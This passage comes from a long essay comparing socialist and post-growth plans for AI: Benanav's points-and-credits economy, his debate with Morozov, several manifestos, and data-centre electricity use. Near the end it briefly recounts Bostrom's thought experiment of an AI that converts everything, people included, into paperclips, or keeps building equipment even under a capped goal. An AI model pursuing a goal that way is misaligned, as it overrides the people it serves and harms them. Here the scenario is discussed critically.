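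The score of zero out of ten is partly a result of the author's sources, which the author admits are almost entirely writing about AI safety, effective altruism, rationalism and analytic philosophy. The map also has a weakness familiar from left-wing utopias. Its author finds that most of the visions describe a destination but skip the dangerous transition to it.

Polls support Merchant's description of the public mood, but they don't show that the left created it. When the Pew Research Center surveyed Americans in June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Republicans had been more worried than Democrats in Pew's earlier surveys. If left-wing criticism were the main cause of this concern, Democrats should be clearly more worried than Republicans.

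Republican political consultants are more likely than Democratic ones to use AI for work every day, by 44% to 28%, according to American Association of Political Consultants figures cited by Transformer. These figures don't measure what voters think.

Pew also found that Democrats were less likely than Republicans to trust the US government to regulate AI effectively, probably in large part because of who was president at the time. This is still a problem for anyone who wants the state to own AI companies, because the voters most likely to support state ownership would have to trust the government with far more than regulation.

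## Benanav's plan for a socialist economy and Morozov's objections, 2025 to 2026

Aaron Benanav published a plan for a whole economy in two long essays in the British journal New Left Review in 2025, before Dan Kagan-Kans complained that hardly anyone on the left was planning for AI. AI plays only a small part in the plan. Evgeny Morozov called the design "unusually detailed" but thought AI exposed a basic mistake in it, and the two debated it in The Ideas Letter, an online magazine.

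### Several goals and no single score

In *Más allá del capitalismo—1*, the Spanish edition of the first essay, Benanav (2025) credits capitalism with raising average real incomes about twentyfold in the richest countries since the 1820s. Competition for profit forced firms to keep cutting costs and inventing products. But he thinks an economy that pursues a single measure neglects everything else, and he makes the same criticism of socialists who wanted to maximise output. Laws and company pledges can add other goals, but managers turn these into targets and meet them without changing much.

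Benanav proposes a "multi-criterial" economy, which would pursue good work, free time, care and a stable climate for their own sake. These goals have no common unit. Suppose a bakery can buy an oven that costs 10 and uses 5 units of energy a day, or one that costs 12 and uses 3. It can rule out a third that costs 13 and uses 4, because the second is better on both counts. The choice between the first two depends on how much the energy matters, and the bakers may disagree with the neighbours about that. Cockshott and Cottrell would have settled it by adding up labour hours. Benanav thinks a common unit makes a political choice look like a calculation, and he wants people to argue about it openly and then vote.

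### Credits and points

The second essay, *Más allá del capitalismo—2* (Benanav 2025), describes the institutions. The economy has two digital currencies, and nobody can exchange one for the other. People receive credits, partly as a basic income and partly as wages, and spend them on things like clothes, restaurants and holidays. Firms use points to pay for materials, premises and labour. Housing, health care, schooling, transport, phones and neighbourhood canteens are free.

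Suppose the economy's budget for three months is 1,000 million points. Voters decide how to divide it. In Benanav's illustration, public services get 25%, consumer goods 25%, associations 20%, administration 15% and future investment 15%. A furniture cooperative that takes in 0.1% of all the credits people spend would receive 0.1% of the 250 million points for consumer goods, or 250,000. The credits its customers paid disappear. The cooperative spends its points on timber, workshop rent and its joiners' labour. Any points left over expire.

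The cooperative therefore can't enrich its members by making cheaper chairs, and it can't save up to buy a rival. To build a second workshop, it has to apply to an Investment Board. Benanav expects firms that don't need to make a profit to spend more on durable products, safer machines and shorter hours. They would still compete for customers, because their budgets would depend on their share of sales.

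Government departments whose unspent budgets expire tend to buy things they don't need in the last weeks of the year. Benanav relies on review committees to catch such spending in his plan, and to stop workers from treating themselves too generously.

Benanav learned from the Soviet Union, which had cash roubles for wages and shopping and a separate kind of rouble, existing only as bank entries, for trade between state firms. The separation worked for a time but broke down when the reforms of the 1980s loosened financial controls. Benanav thinks software would maintain such a separation where officials failed, because the system would have no way to turn points into credits. But software can't detect a joiner who builds a wardrobe from the cooperative's timber and swaps it for a car repair. Open accounts would make such swaps harder to hide on a large scale.

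### The bodies that decide

| Body | Members | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Investment Board, one for each sector | Workers, consumers, community representatives and experts | Creates and closes firms, and chooses which projects to fund |
| Evaluation Committee | People drawn by lot from similar firms, users, experts and the local community | Reviews a firm's work; a firm that keeps failing goes into receivership |
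| Technical Association, for each field of work | Everyone qualified in the field, with or without a job | Trains members, hires them out to firms and pays their wages |
| Coordinating Committee, perhaps three at a time | Left open | Subsidises projects in many sectors that serve one large goal |
| Free Association | Volunteers | Pursues art, research, religion, sport or politics |

The Technical Associations separate what firms pay for labour from what workers earn. When electricians are scarce, firms pay more points to hire them, which encourages firms to use fewer. The associations negotiate electricians' wages, which are paid in credits, among themselves. They could raise these wages to attract recruits, or raise nurses' wages because the public values nursing. Credits add up to a fixed share of the economy's output, so more for one occupation means less for the others. An electrician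 who leaves a firm keeps her pay level as long as she maintains the standards of her trade.

Benanav leaves open how to elect the Investment Boards. The workers and users of each sector could choose their own board, or parties could compete for seats on all the boards in a national vote. He also suggests giving each board two chambers, one elected by each method.

Board members would consult the Data Matrix, an open database that would record every payment in points and, anonymously, every payment in credits. It would also hold figures on pollution, working conditions and well-being. Its forecasts would not be binding. Benanav does see a use for AI here. A journalist or a residents' group could use something like ChatGPT to ask the Matrix what would happen if investment went into denser public housing.

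Benanav's Coordinating Committees deal with changes too big for one sector. Citizens drawn by lot could examine rival plans before the public chooses one in a referendum, and the committee would then help pay for projects that fit the chosen plan. For example, a committee could bring a four-day week closer by subsidising automation. In the Free Sector, everyone gets an equal allowance of "free points" to give to clubs, churches, research groups or political parties. These associations can rent rooms and equipment but can't hire staff, because Benanav wants the work to stay voluntary, though a large political party would find that hard.

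### A school district asks for its own AI

Benanav applied the process to AI in *A Real Political Economy of Technology*, his reply to Morozov in The Ideas Letter. A school that wants to try existing AI tools can start at once, using its ordinary budget and its staff's time. A district that wants its own system, with software designed for its curriculum and the hardware and technicians to run it, has to ask the education board. In his example, the district's system would cost 20 to 30 million points out of an annual investment budget of 100 million.

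The district first needs a firm that can build the system, because the boards won't fund a project without one. The proposal must cover cost, feasibility, suppliers and risks, and explain what the system would do for pupils and staff. The firm may get a bonus in credits for writing it. The board's staff check the costs and point out anything that looks unworkable, but don't reduce the proposal to a score.

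Suppose the board has 60 million points left after setting aside 40 million for upkeep, and three proposals to consider. The AI system would need 25 million, insulating old school buildings 30 million, and new nurseries 20 million. The total is 75 million, so the board can fund any two but not all three. Teachers might back the AI system because it would cut their marking, while parents might prefer the nurseries. A member who thinks the system would put pupils under surveillance can start a veto procedure, and the district can revise a blocked proposal and try again the next year.

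If a Coordinating Committee is working towards a four-day week and thinks the system would save teachers enough hours, it can pay 15 million of the cost. All three proposals then fit exactly. An Evaluation Committee later publishes the results, and the board can extend the system to other districts, change it or scrap it.

Few left-wing writers have explained in this much detail who decides. But the district's system would probably rely on a large general model, which costs far more to train than a school board could afford, and Benanav doesn't say which board would fund one. He also doesn't explain how a district would pay an American company, which has no use for points.

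### Morozov's case for many experiments

Morozov had attacked the plan in *Socialism After AI*, published in The Ideas Letter. He thinks socialists have usually treated technology as neutral equipment that does harm in capitalist hands and would do good in socialist hands. He argues that language models show why this is a mistake. Companies train them on cheaply collected text and charge for access, and they chose a chat window partly to encourage attachment. A socialist government that took over a model would inherit those choices.

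This makes it hard for an Investment Board to judge AI. The board compares a proposal with what people value, but people's ideas of good teaching, authorship or intimacy change as they use AI. "Nobody voted to make chatting to bots part of everyday life," Morozov writes. He imagines a board that requires AI systems to be fair, private, energy-efficient and good for well-being. The board gets software that is correct and balanced, yet users still feel that someone designed it without consulting them.

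Morozov also complains that Benanav's economy "steers (democratically) rather than invents". Benanav puts most free creativity in the Free Sector and expects firms to carry out priorities set elsewhere. Morozov thinks people discover new wants and abilities while making and using things. Capitalism attracts people with the promise of new abilities, and he wants socialists to offer a rival promise.

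Morozov's alternative is a large number of AI projects run by cities, cooperatives and political movements, alongside the corporate ones. A city government might maintain open models trained on public documents and local knowledge, and use them in schools, clinics and housing offices under rules that residents set. Artists and archivists might build models for endangered languages and regional cultures. He would judge each project by whether it gives people new skills and understanding, and by which people gain them. A tool that lets pupils and teachers work in their own dialect would rate well by this standard. He expects many projects to fail, and wants people to be free to change or abandon them.

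As in the Boston Review forum, Morozov leaves out the costs, and he doesn't say who would own the computers. He was more specific in a 2019 Berlin speech, published in Eurozine as *Digital socialism*. He said that ten American and Chinese companies were each spending 10 to 12 billion dollars a year on AI research, and that about 90% of this was wasted because they were all teaching machines the same skills. He wanted a single public AI infrastructure that would charge big companies the most, small ones less, and charities and activists nothing. This infrastructure would combine well with his later proposal, since training a large model is expensive and adapting it to a city's documents is comparatively cheap.

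### Who chooses

Benanav replied in The Ideas Letter that AI is not a special case, because railways, electricity and the internet also spread before anyone knew what they were for. People often make choices that will change what they value, such as having a child or moving to another country. Under his plan, a small experiment would need nobody's permission. But a system for all of a city's schools or clinics takes computers, electricity and skilled people away from other uses, and Morozov never says who would choose between such projects, or between them and wind farms. Benanav wants rival groups on each board to argue for different futures. Values would then become clearer through what the boards fund and the results.

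Benanav is right that someone has to choose, as Morozov's own examples show. If ten cities each want a model and there are enough chips for four, somebody has to pick the four. Benanav's answer about values is weaker. By the time the district's proposal reaches the education board, its members may have used commercial AI tools for years, which will have influenced what they think good teaching is. Benanav can call this learning from experience, but if a company designed the tools to keep people using them, it has had more influence over the members than the district has.

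In *The Socialist Charcuterie Board*, Morozov denied that he had set local experiments against collective control, pointing out that he had asked for institutions that could support experiments "at scale, with real resources". That is fair, but he still gave no rule for dividing the resources. Most of the reply attacks Benanav's plan. Morozov argues that values pass in only one direction, from the Free Sector to the boards and then to the firms, that they lose meaning along the way, and that nothing carries them back from the workplace.

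This is partly wrong. In one of Benanav's examples, an association of care workers rejects time-and-motion studies as a way to measure its work, and gets the Data Matrix to use interviews and written observations instead. The care workers discover through their work what matters about it, and then change how everyone else measures it.

Morozov is more persuasive about efficiency. A firm that keeps overspending its points can end up in receivership, so it has to treat care or sustainability as a cost before it can pursue either. For example, a care home that wants its staff to talk with residents for an extra half-hour must count that time and defend it to a committee. Morozov asks what it would mean to pursue care "caringly" instead, and admits that nobody knows. A municipal care home in one of his experiments would have the same problem, because it would also have limited staff.

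Morozov thinks the worst failing of Benanav's plan is that nobody would fight for it. He suspects most people would rather colonise Mars than hold meetings about which lights to turn off. He adds that defenders of the market have moved on from the 1930s argument about planning, and quotes a 1991 article in which the economists James Buchanan and Viktor Vanberg wrote that the market "neither maximizes nor minimizes anything" and simply lets people try things out. His example of the appeal of trying things out is Claude Code, Anthropic's agent that writes working software from ordinary instructions. In his view, someone using it to build a prototype is doing serious work and also feels free.

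The contrast with Mars is unfair to Benanav, whose proposed public services include swimming pools, saunas, recording studios, hiking trails and nearly all books, films and music. He also imagines hobbyists building robots because they enjoy the challenge. This account is utopian but short, and he deliberately keeps his own preferences out of the design. Many people might join a movement for the free housing and extra time off that his Investment Boards are meant to deliver, though few would join one for the boards themselves.

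Morozov also accused Benanav of having no political strategy. In *Beyond capitalism*, a May report for the Autonomy Institute, Benanav (2026) answers that a country could reach a socialist economy through a sequence of major reforms, each changing the balance of power enough to make the next one possible. The difficulty is that firms using points would have to trade for years with firms using ordinary money, and the barrier between points and private income would be weakest then. Owners could also stop investing, as Benanav warned in 2020 when he wrote about basic income.

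Morozov declined to write his own plan. He says he once worked on the same puzzles, solved many of them and found that the solutions mattered less than he had hoped. Without a plan, he says something about only one of the six questions, how people would spend their time, and very little about the gains or the transition.

Leif Weatherby, a scholar at New York University, thought Benanav and Morozov had both missed something. According to the summary in The Ideas Letter, he sees AI as the product of a century of capitalist thinking about how to make the best decision. He therefore thinks it is best suited to replacing the work of chief executives and company boards, who gather data and choose between options. He does not recommend doing so: "Should we do this? Probably not." Morozov replied that he would believe it when an AI persuaded the rulers of Saudi Arabia to write a billion-dollar cheque,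 because the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic mostly work by telling stories and winning belief.

Weatherby's argument could apply to Investment Boards too. If software can weigh options for a company, it can cost and compare a school district's proposals faster than the board's members can. Benanav could use the problem of the ovens to answer that software can rule out the options that are worse in every way, but people have to vote on the rest because they care about different things and disagree. However, members who can't check a forecast may approve whichever option the software ranks highest.

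### Cheaper AI and working agents

Benanav wants to spend on green energy before AI, and he supports this with claims about AI that were already doubtful when he made them. He wrote that AI lacks the "rapid and sustained cost declines" of solar, wind and batteries, that AI agents, which carry out complex tasks on their own, "remain undelivered", and that productivity gains are hard to find outside narrow uses. He has doubted AI's economic importance for years. His *A new framework for a multi-dimensional economy built around human complexity* lists a 2023 interview called "Chatbots Won't Take Many Jobs" among his work.

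The claim about costs is wrong. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents, or 750 times less, under eighteen months later. By comparison, electricity from new solar plants took roughly the whole of the 2010s to become ten times cheaper.

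His point about energy holds up better, because cheaper answers don't reduce total electricity use if people ask for far more of them. In April 2025 the International Energy Agency expected data centres to use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, more than twice as much as in 2024 and nearly 3% of the world's electricity, with AI as the main reason for the increase. That is enough for data centres to compete with heat pumps and electric cars for power in some places.

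The claim about agents is also wrong, and Morozov described an agent that works in the same issue of the magazine. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. If they all ran throughout, they used about a hundred years of machine time. Agents also do more ordinary work. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (July 2026), He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. The developers proposed twice as many code changes, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise.

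His doubt about productivity still has some support. AI agents do a great deal of work, but much of it doesn't yet reach customers, and people still direct most of it. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) described research in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. In October, Google DeepMind said that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of its code changes (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*).

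These corrections undermine Benanav's technical case for putting green energy first, but they do much less to weaken his argument that someone has to choose. Suppose 10 million of the school system's 25 million points pay for computing and the rest for technicians, training and equipment. If computing costs fall 13-fold in a year, the same system will cost about 16 million points the next year. The board may be wise to wait, but it will still have to give up something else to pay for the system.

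Falling costs also help Morozov. Each year, more of what a school wants from AI fits into its ordinary budget, which it can spend without approval under Benanav's plan. More of the experiments Morozov asks for could then go ahead without a board. The boards would mainly decide about new large models, data centres and power supply, which are also the things companies now decide with the least public input.

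### If machines did most of the work

Benanav did not design his economy for advanced AI. He expects teaching, care and health services to still need a lot of labour, and thinks a modern economy needs more specialists. Yet his economy would survive the loss of most jobs better than Cockshott and Cottrell's labour credits or the trade unions' contracts. If machines replaced most joiners, firms would spend fewer points on hiring them, but the total of credits wouldn't fall, because voters decide what share of output it represents, and there would be no owners to take what the firms saved.

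Qualified joiners would keep their pay level while they looked for work, though perhaps not permanently, since the associations can lower wages in occupations with too many members. If that happened in most occupations, people would depend increasingly on the basic income. Benanav calls this income limited and gives no amount, so his answer about the gains is incomplete where advanced AI would test it. An association of people whose skills nobody needs would also have less bargaining power, and its expert representatives would have less to tell the boards.

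### The parking fine

In September 2026 Morozov put his case to Swedish readers in Flamman's *Så kan AI bli en kraft för frigörelse* ("How AI can become a force for liberation"). He begins with Loren Cole, a 37-year-old cook whom a private company fined £60 for parking in Ormskirk, northern England, in July 2024. Cole contested the fine with ChatGPT's help, won in court, billed the company for his time and came away with £462. Morozov compares him to tenants who use AI against landlords and patients who use it against insurers. He calls AI the left's greatest opportunity in a century and thinks the left is missing it, though he says such uses are not revolutionary politics.

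He attributes this to a narrow idea of work. The left focuses on who gets what, which he calls the politics of distribution, so it treats AI as another dispute about jobs and pay. He wants to add a politics of inheritance, concerned with what people are able to become. People put their abilities into tools, words and machines that outlast them. Under capitalism, those abilities come back to people as goods to buy or orders to follow, as when managers timed skilled workers with a stopwatch and handed them instruction cards. With AI, people get back the abilities themselves, such as advice, language and judgement, but have to rent them by the month.

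The two kinds of politics correspond closely to distributional and utopian accounts, and Morozov is right that the left has written far more distributional accounts of AI. His account of Cole is less convincing. He says that Cole's victory almost certainly became training material, which is a guess, and that Cole's neighbours inherit nothing from it. If the guess is right, a later model may advise them better because of cases like Cole's, and many of them can use it for free. But they have no say in what the company keeps, what it charges, or whether the next version will help people contest a fine. A city with its own model could save the winning arguments and offer them to everyone, though it would need computers to run the model and approval for the budget.

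## Socialist manifestos and ecological programmes, 2025 to 2026

Benanav and Morozov spoke only for themselves, but other socialists have written about AI in the hope that a party or movement would take up their ideas. Most start from the claims that AI could free people from drudgery and that private owners are preventing it. The Communist Party USA's *The dual nature of AI* expresses the hope that AI "becomes a force for liberation". It is harder to say what happens once the private owners are gone. Some ecological economists have worked on that question in more detail than most of the socialists, though these economists want rich countries to stop pursuing growth.

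### Free AI and elected inspectors

Rezgar Akrawi was active in Iraqi communist parties until 2000 and now develops e-government systems in Denmark. In March 2025 he published a free book on AI and the left, which has been translated into thirty-two other languages, according to Leanpub's *Capitalist Artificial Intelligence, Challenges for the Left and Possible Alternatives*. *The Leftist Alternative to Artificial Intelligence* (Akrawi, 2025) sets out ten points based on the book. Much of it denounces monopolies, but it also makes a fairly specific proposal.

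Everyone would get AI as a free public service, including the advanced features that companies charge for. The models would be open-source, so anyone could inspect and change them. Oversight bodies of workers, academics, human rights advocates and technical experts would audit the systems, and no developer could sell one before the public had reviewed it. Planners would use AI to work out what people need and match production to it. Automation would shorten working hours, and people would keep secure jobs at equal wages.

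Akrawi (2026), in *The Responsibility of the Left in the Battle for Artificial Intelligence*, calls for the oversight bodies to be elected and says more about cooperatives. He wants the people who will use a system to choose the problem it solves, because nurses know which paperwork keeps them from patients and factory workers know which tasks wear them out for no purpose. The Lucas Aerospace stewards reasoned similarly when they asked their members what to make.

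The later essay leaves out two earlier ideas. One was software that could shut down the production systems of employers who ban unions, which Akrawi had suggested as a last resort under authoritarian governments. The other was shorter hours, his clearest statement of how an ordinary week would improve. He still promises stable employment, but also claims that society can now meet most people's needs with minimal human effort. If so, there isn't enough necessary work to give everyone a full-time job, and somebody has to decide how to share that work.

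He doesn't say what any of this would cost. He argues that recent experiments show advanced models don't need enormous budgets, and *Algorithms of control and the politics of digital liberation* (Akrawi, 2026), the version of his essay in a socialist journal, links to a news story about the Chinese company DeepSeek. But DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund that already owned thousands of chips. A cooperative could download and run a model like DeepSeek's for far less than it costs to train one, but it would then depend on the company for the next version. The cost of running a free service also grows with every user.

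*Reflections on Rezgar Akrawi's Article on Artificial Intelligence* objects that Akrawi treats capitalism as one thing. Manufacturers use AI to organise production and control workers, while banks use it to manage risk, and the different kinds of capital compete with one another. These divisions matter for the transition, which Akrawi leaves to a future international alliance of the digital left. For instance, a hospital chain that rents AI by the month might support a cheap public model that AI companies would fight.

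### The "Anti-AI Manifesto" and the DSA

Zhao Levi's *Anti-AI Manifesto* (2026), a letter to the Marxist magazine Cosmonaut, summarises a manifesto of some 16,000 words with the same name. Levi opposes the AI industry, defined as the attempt by capitalists to build AI into the whole economy, and blames it for damage to the arts, universities and the environment. Despite the title, Levi thinks that AI and other modern technologies have proved that society could abolish class, scarcity and alienation, and that under socialism people could eventually abolish labour itself.

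Levi proposes to reach this future through "dual power", a revolutionary term for institutions that workers build alongside existing ones until they can replace them. He asks readers to join a democratic socialist party, help organise workers, and accept that establishing democracy will require violence.

In *AI Socialism*, a sympathetic essay, the libertarian socialist Chapman (2026) writes that dual power has a defensive and a constructive side. Unions and artists would resist harmful uses of AI, while cooperatives and public institutions would build services good enough to replace the private companies. Levi also imagines a single democratic "caretaker" system that does most necessary work, and offers it as an example for readers to criticise. Chapman asks who can inspect an organisation's mistakes, or leave it, if it alone runs the main AI. The caretaker could also make AI-generated media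 identifiable, but a system that records everything people generate could be used to watch them.

Levi calls predictions of imminent superintelligence overblown and dismisses AI safety groups' warnings of catastrophe as "meaningless objections". This is hard to reconcile with the caretaker, because a machine that does nearly all of a society's work has to stay under human control whoever owns it, and changing the owner doesn't make that easier.

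Chapman's own proposals are more practical. Data-centre technicians, model developers, content moderators and grid workers would elect councils that could see budgets, safety reports and deployment plans. Voters could recall their delegates at any time. Patients, tenants and benefit recipients would have seats too, because AI can harm people who don't work on it. A public fund might own the most important computers but would have no monopoly. Chapman admits that buying chips, maintaining buildings and hiring skilled staff remain unsolved problems for the alternatives he and Levi want.

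On 22 September Levi published a self-critique. As Chapman reports it, Levi thought the manifesto had announced a revolutionary answer before any organisation existed that could debate and adopt one. Levi now wants the Democratic Socialists of America (DSA) to set up a national working group to bring AI proposals to its 2027 convention. The DSA's existing programme condemns layoffs and surveillance that companies present as AI progress, but Chapman says it does not settle how a socialist society would develop AI or share the gains.

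The group would have to persuade members who want nothing to do with AI. In June 2026 the Chicago chapter voted to ban its own use of AI and resist its spread elsewhere (*Against AI*, Midwest Socialist, 2026). The article supports the ban partly by citing a study, "Your Brain on ChatGPT", as proof that AI reduces brain function. The study recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays, which is too little evidence to show a general decline. The New York chapter is also divided. According to Capelouto's *How AI divided New York's democratic socialists* (2026), its members agree that the industry is bad but disagree about why. A chapter could consistently ban chatbots from its own office and still support public ownership of data centres, but it would need to take a position on ownership.

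### A party with its own chatbot

The Socialist Equality Party, a small American Trotskyist party, takes nearly the opposite view from Chicago's. At its congress in August 2026 it unanimously adopted a resolution, published in World Socialist Web Site's *AI and the fight for socialism* (2026). The opening points mostly denounce job cuts, the tracking of immigrants, and the use of AI to choose bombing targets in Iran and Gaza. The party counts nearly 400,000 job cuts announced by American employers in the first five months of 2026, with AI as the leading reason given. A count of 87,000 cuts attributed to AI over the same months would make it the stated reason for a little over a fifth of the total.

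The hopeful part rests on Leon Trotsky's argument from the 1920s that "the wage-slave can only be freed through the machine". The party blames private ownership and rivalry between nations. It calls hostility to the technology itself a modern form of Luddism and compares it to hysteria about vaccines. The comparison is unfair to people who have lost work to AI, because they know what harmed them.

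Unlike most of the left, the movement the party belongs to has built an AI tool, a chatbot that teaches Marxism. It launched in December 2025 and is described in World Socialist Web Site's *Introducing Socialism AI*. The movement argues that AI outside capitalist control could shorten the working day and give billions of people access to science and culture. In a May Day speech quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2026), Evan Blake, who also introduced the resolution, blamed AI's harms on the social relations around it. This is an argument against capitalist ownership of AI, but the chatbot gives little idea of how workers would use AI to run something like a power grid.

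Other Marxists disagree about how powerful AI will become. In *Marxism in the Age of AI*, Villarreal (2026) thinks that current methods are on track for AGI, that left-wing scepticism has distorted socialists' judgement, and that AGI will bring a new economic logic. In *How to Survive Artificial Intelligence*, Griziotti (2026) sees AI mainly as an instrument of war and surveillance. He proposes small alternatives, such as data cooperatives and mesh networks, in which people's own devices relay messages without a telecoms company. His editors concede that these might not add up to a full programme.

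### The post-growth roadmap

Post-growth ecological economists think rich countries should aim to provide enough for everyone within ecological limits instead of pursuing rising output. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) apply this view to AI alignment, the effort to get AI systems to act as people intend. They argue that nobody can align AI with human well-being inside an economy that aims at something else, and that building AGI in a growth economy would mean training it to pursue growth.

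Taken literally, this is wrong because developers don't train models to raise GDP. But a weaker version is convincing, because companies racing for customers have reasons to test less, release sooner and make their products hard to stop using.

The paper's remedy is "satisficing", which means meeting several needs well enough without pushing any one goal to an extreme. It uses the Doughnut, a diagram by the economist Kate Raworth, as a guide. The inner ring marks the least that people need of things like health and education, and the outer ring marks how much pressure the planet can take. The roadmap matches measures to problems.

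| Problem | Measures | How they would work |
|---|---|---|
| Machines replace workers | Job guarantee; shorter hours; basic income or free public services | The state funds useful jobs that markets neglect, such as mental health support and restoring land |
| Inequality | Progressive taxes; maximum income and wealth | The law sets a ceiling as well as higher rates |
| Savings that lead to more use | Resource caps; taxes on environmental damage | The state limits energy for data centres, or makes it cost more |
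| Race between AI companies | Democratic ownership; not-for-profit firms | The main labs become non-profits under collective ownership |
| Unequal power between countries | AI as a global commons; shared development; new measures of progress | Countries build AI together, as they run the CERN physics laboratory |
| Undemocratic decisions | Direct and economic democracy; public deliberation; many centres of authority | Citizens' assemblies debate AI, and no single body controls it |
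| Loss of purpose | Job guarantee; collective limits; identity beyond paid work | Communities decide together how much is enough |
| AI with the wrong goals | A different economic aim; satisficing; tools before agents | People use specialised systems and keep the decisions |

The roadmap covers more of the six questions than any of the socialist manifestos, but it gives no numbers, such as a tax rate, an income ceiling or a level for the caps.

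O'Neill and colleagues would rather fund jobs than a basic income, which they fear would leave a "meaning vacuum". They compared 417 occupations and found that, on 2013 estimates, the jobs most open to automation were the less satisfying ones. On 2023 estimates the pattern weakened or even reversed, because AI can now do parts of the work of teachers, therapists and executives. The newer estimates measure how many tasks AI could help with, so they don't show that these jobs will disappear. Still, an unregulated market might automate work people like and leave them work they hate, and O'Neill and colleagues want policy to protect the work people like and automate the rest. That would mean limiting AI in teaching or therapy, though a pupil without a good teacher might prefer to learn from AI.

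The OpenResearch trial gives little support to the fear that people would lose meaning without work. Recipients took more leisure and did not feel worse, though most of them still had jobs.

Satisficing is a reasonable aim for an economy but a weaker safety measure for an AI. O'Neill and colleagues rely on Nick Bostrom's story of a machine that turns everything, including people, into paperclips because its only goal is to make as many as possible. But Bostrom pointed out that setting a limit may not help, because a machine told to make exactly a million could keep building equipment to check its count.

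The preference for tools over agents also partly postpones the future the paper is about, because AI can't take over most work if a person must direct every step. Yet the paper ends by describing an AGI that allocates goods by need, with citizens voting on the plans it draws up. O'Neill and colleagues think AGI might remove the computing obstacle to planning, although Cockshott and Cottrell had largely dealt with that obstacle by 1993. O'Neill and colleagues make a stronger suggestion when they say that advanced models might understand people's needs better than institutions do now, which at least addresses Hayek's point about scattered knowledge.

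### More goods or more time

Levi and Akrawi expect AI to end scarcity, as Bastani did. O'Neill and colleagues worry that this abundance, by making goods very cheap, could turn consumption into a substitute for purpose and, without limits, lead to ecological collapse.

Post-growth writers want rich countries to use the gains from AI for more free time rather than more goods, as the workers at the example firm did when they moved to a 13-hour week.

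The best argument for more production is that a great many people still lack decent housing, health care and reliable power. Post-growth writers partly accept this, since their criticism is of growth in wealthy countries. Their own best argument is that humanity has crossed seven of nine "planetary boundaries", the limits scientists consider safe for things like climate and fresh water, and that past a certain income more money adds little to well-being. They also think output is closely tied to energy and material use. The tie is looser than they suggest for carbon. Britain has halved emissions within its borders since 1990 while its economy grew by roughly four-fifths, though part of that cut came from importing goods made elsewhere. The tie is tighter for materials. GDP doesn't help settle the argument, because it counts a pound spent on vaccines the same as a pound spent on flights.

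Abundance also requires machines that can handle physical objects. Brice (2026), in *Is an eco-socialist AI possible?*, published in a magazine of the Trotskyist Fourth International, thinks difficulty with physical work is one of two technical limits on today's AI. AI learns from huge amounts of data, and the internet has plenty of text and images but hardly anything on how firmly to grip a glass. Robots have to learn that by trying repeatedly, which is slow and expensive. If he is right, AI will make software and advice plentiful well before it makes houses plentiful.

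Brice's other limit is that AI of this kind needs enormous infrastructure, which only very large organisations can build and run. This would be a serious problem for Akrawi's cooperatives if they had to train their own models, but a much smaller one if they ran models trained by others. Brice separates the scientific advances, which he thinks people could use in other ways, from products like ChatGPT, which companies developed for profit. He asks socialists to consider what the working class could do with the science, which is a more useful starting point than asking whether AI is good or bad.

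### Electricity

The International Energy Agency expects data centres' electricity use to rise from about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 to 945 in 2030, which looks manageable to people who expect abundance. Countries installed around 600 gigawatts of solar panels in 2024, which should generate roughly 700 terawatt-hours a year, more than the expected rise of 530. The agency also estimated that wide use of existing AI applications, for instance to run factories and buildings more efficiently, could cut emissions by about 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035, roughly three to five times the emissions it expected data centres to cause. It warned that nothing yet guarantees such wide use. The solar panels are also needed to replace coal.

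The post-growth reply is the rebound effect, in which people respond to efficiency by using more. O'Neill and colleagues collected two figures that illustrate it. Between 2019 and 2024 the computing power of installed Nvidia chips doubled about every 10 months, while the energy efficiency of the best AI hardware doubled only every 23 months. Computing power therefore grew about 2.3-fold a year and efficiency about 1.4-fold. If the chips all ran equally hard and were as efficient as the best, their electricity use rose by about 60% a year. The agency expects electricity use by AI servers to grow more slowly, by about 30% a year to 2030, but that would still double it in under three years.

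A resource cap would break this link. Suppose a country allows its data centres 100 units of electricity, and each unit powers 1,000 answers. If chips become twice as efficient, people get 200,000 answers instead of 100,000, and electricity use stays at 100 units. A tax would raise the price of electricity, but use could still grow if customers were willing to pay. A cap needs a rule for sharing the answers, because if companies sell them to the highest bidder, an advertising agency may outbid a school. Data centres could also move to a country without a cap.

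American politicians on the left have mostly asked for a pause. New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium on AI data centres, according to Earthjustice's *NYS Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium*. Governor Kathy Hochul then imposed the first statewide moratorium by executive order, according to Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026). Rep. Ocasio-Cortez's office has published a bill to halt data centre construction and expansion nationally until strong safeguards exist. A pause gives a government time to set a cap or a tax, but it doesn't change existing data centres or who owns them.

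Campaigners get more support by talking about household bills than about planetary boundaries. Earthjustice says that one in four New Yorkers already can't afford their energy bills. NYC-DSA's *Resolution* on generative AI warns that data centres will raise electricity bills by 8% nationally in five years and by 25% regionally. These figures match a 2025 study from Carnegie Mellon and North Carolina State universities, which projected the 25% rise for central and northern Virginia, where data centres are most concentrated. It is not a forecast for New York.

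### An economy built around something else

The AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the social effects of AI, would rather plan a good future in which AI plays little part. *Promote an Economic Agenda That Decenters AI* notes that AI companies accounted for over 80% of American stock market gains in 2025, and that shares make up nearly 30% of households' net worth. If the whole market fell by a third, households would lose about a tenth of their wealth. The institute wants the country to stop depending on one industry, regulate concentrated corporate power and invest in industries that provide good jobs.

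In a 2025 report, the AI Now Institute argued that the industry's vision is harmful whether or not the technology works well. This argument is stronger than the claim that AI is a fraud, because it would still hold if the models improved. But the institute's investment advice depends on what AI can do. If AI could do most paid work, it could do most of the jobs in the industries the institute wants to support, and employers there would have the same reason to automate as employers elsewhere. The government would then have to pay to keep people in work, much as O'Neill and colleagues propose, and a good part of the tax revenue might have to come from AI companies.

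## The Sanders bill for public ownership of AI companies, June 2026

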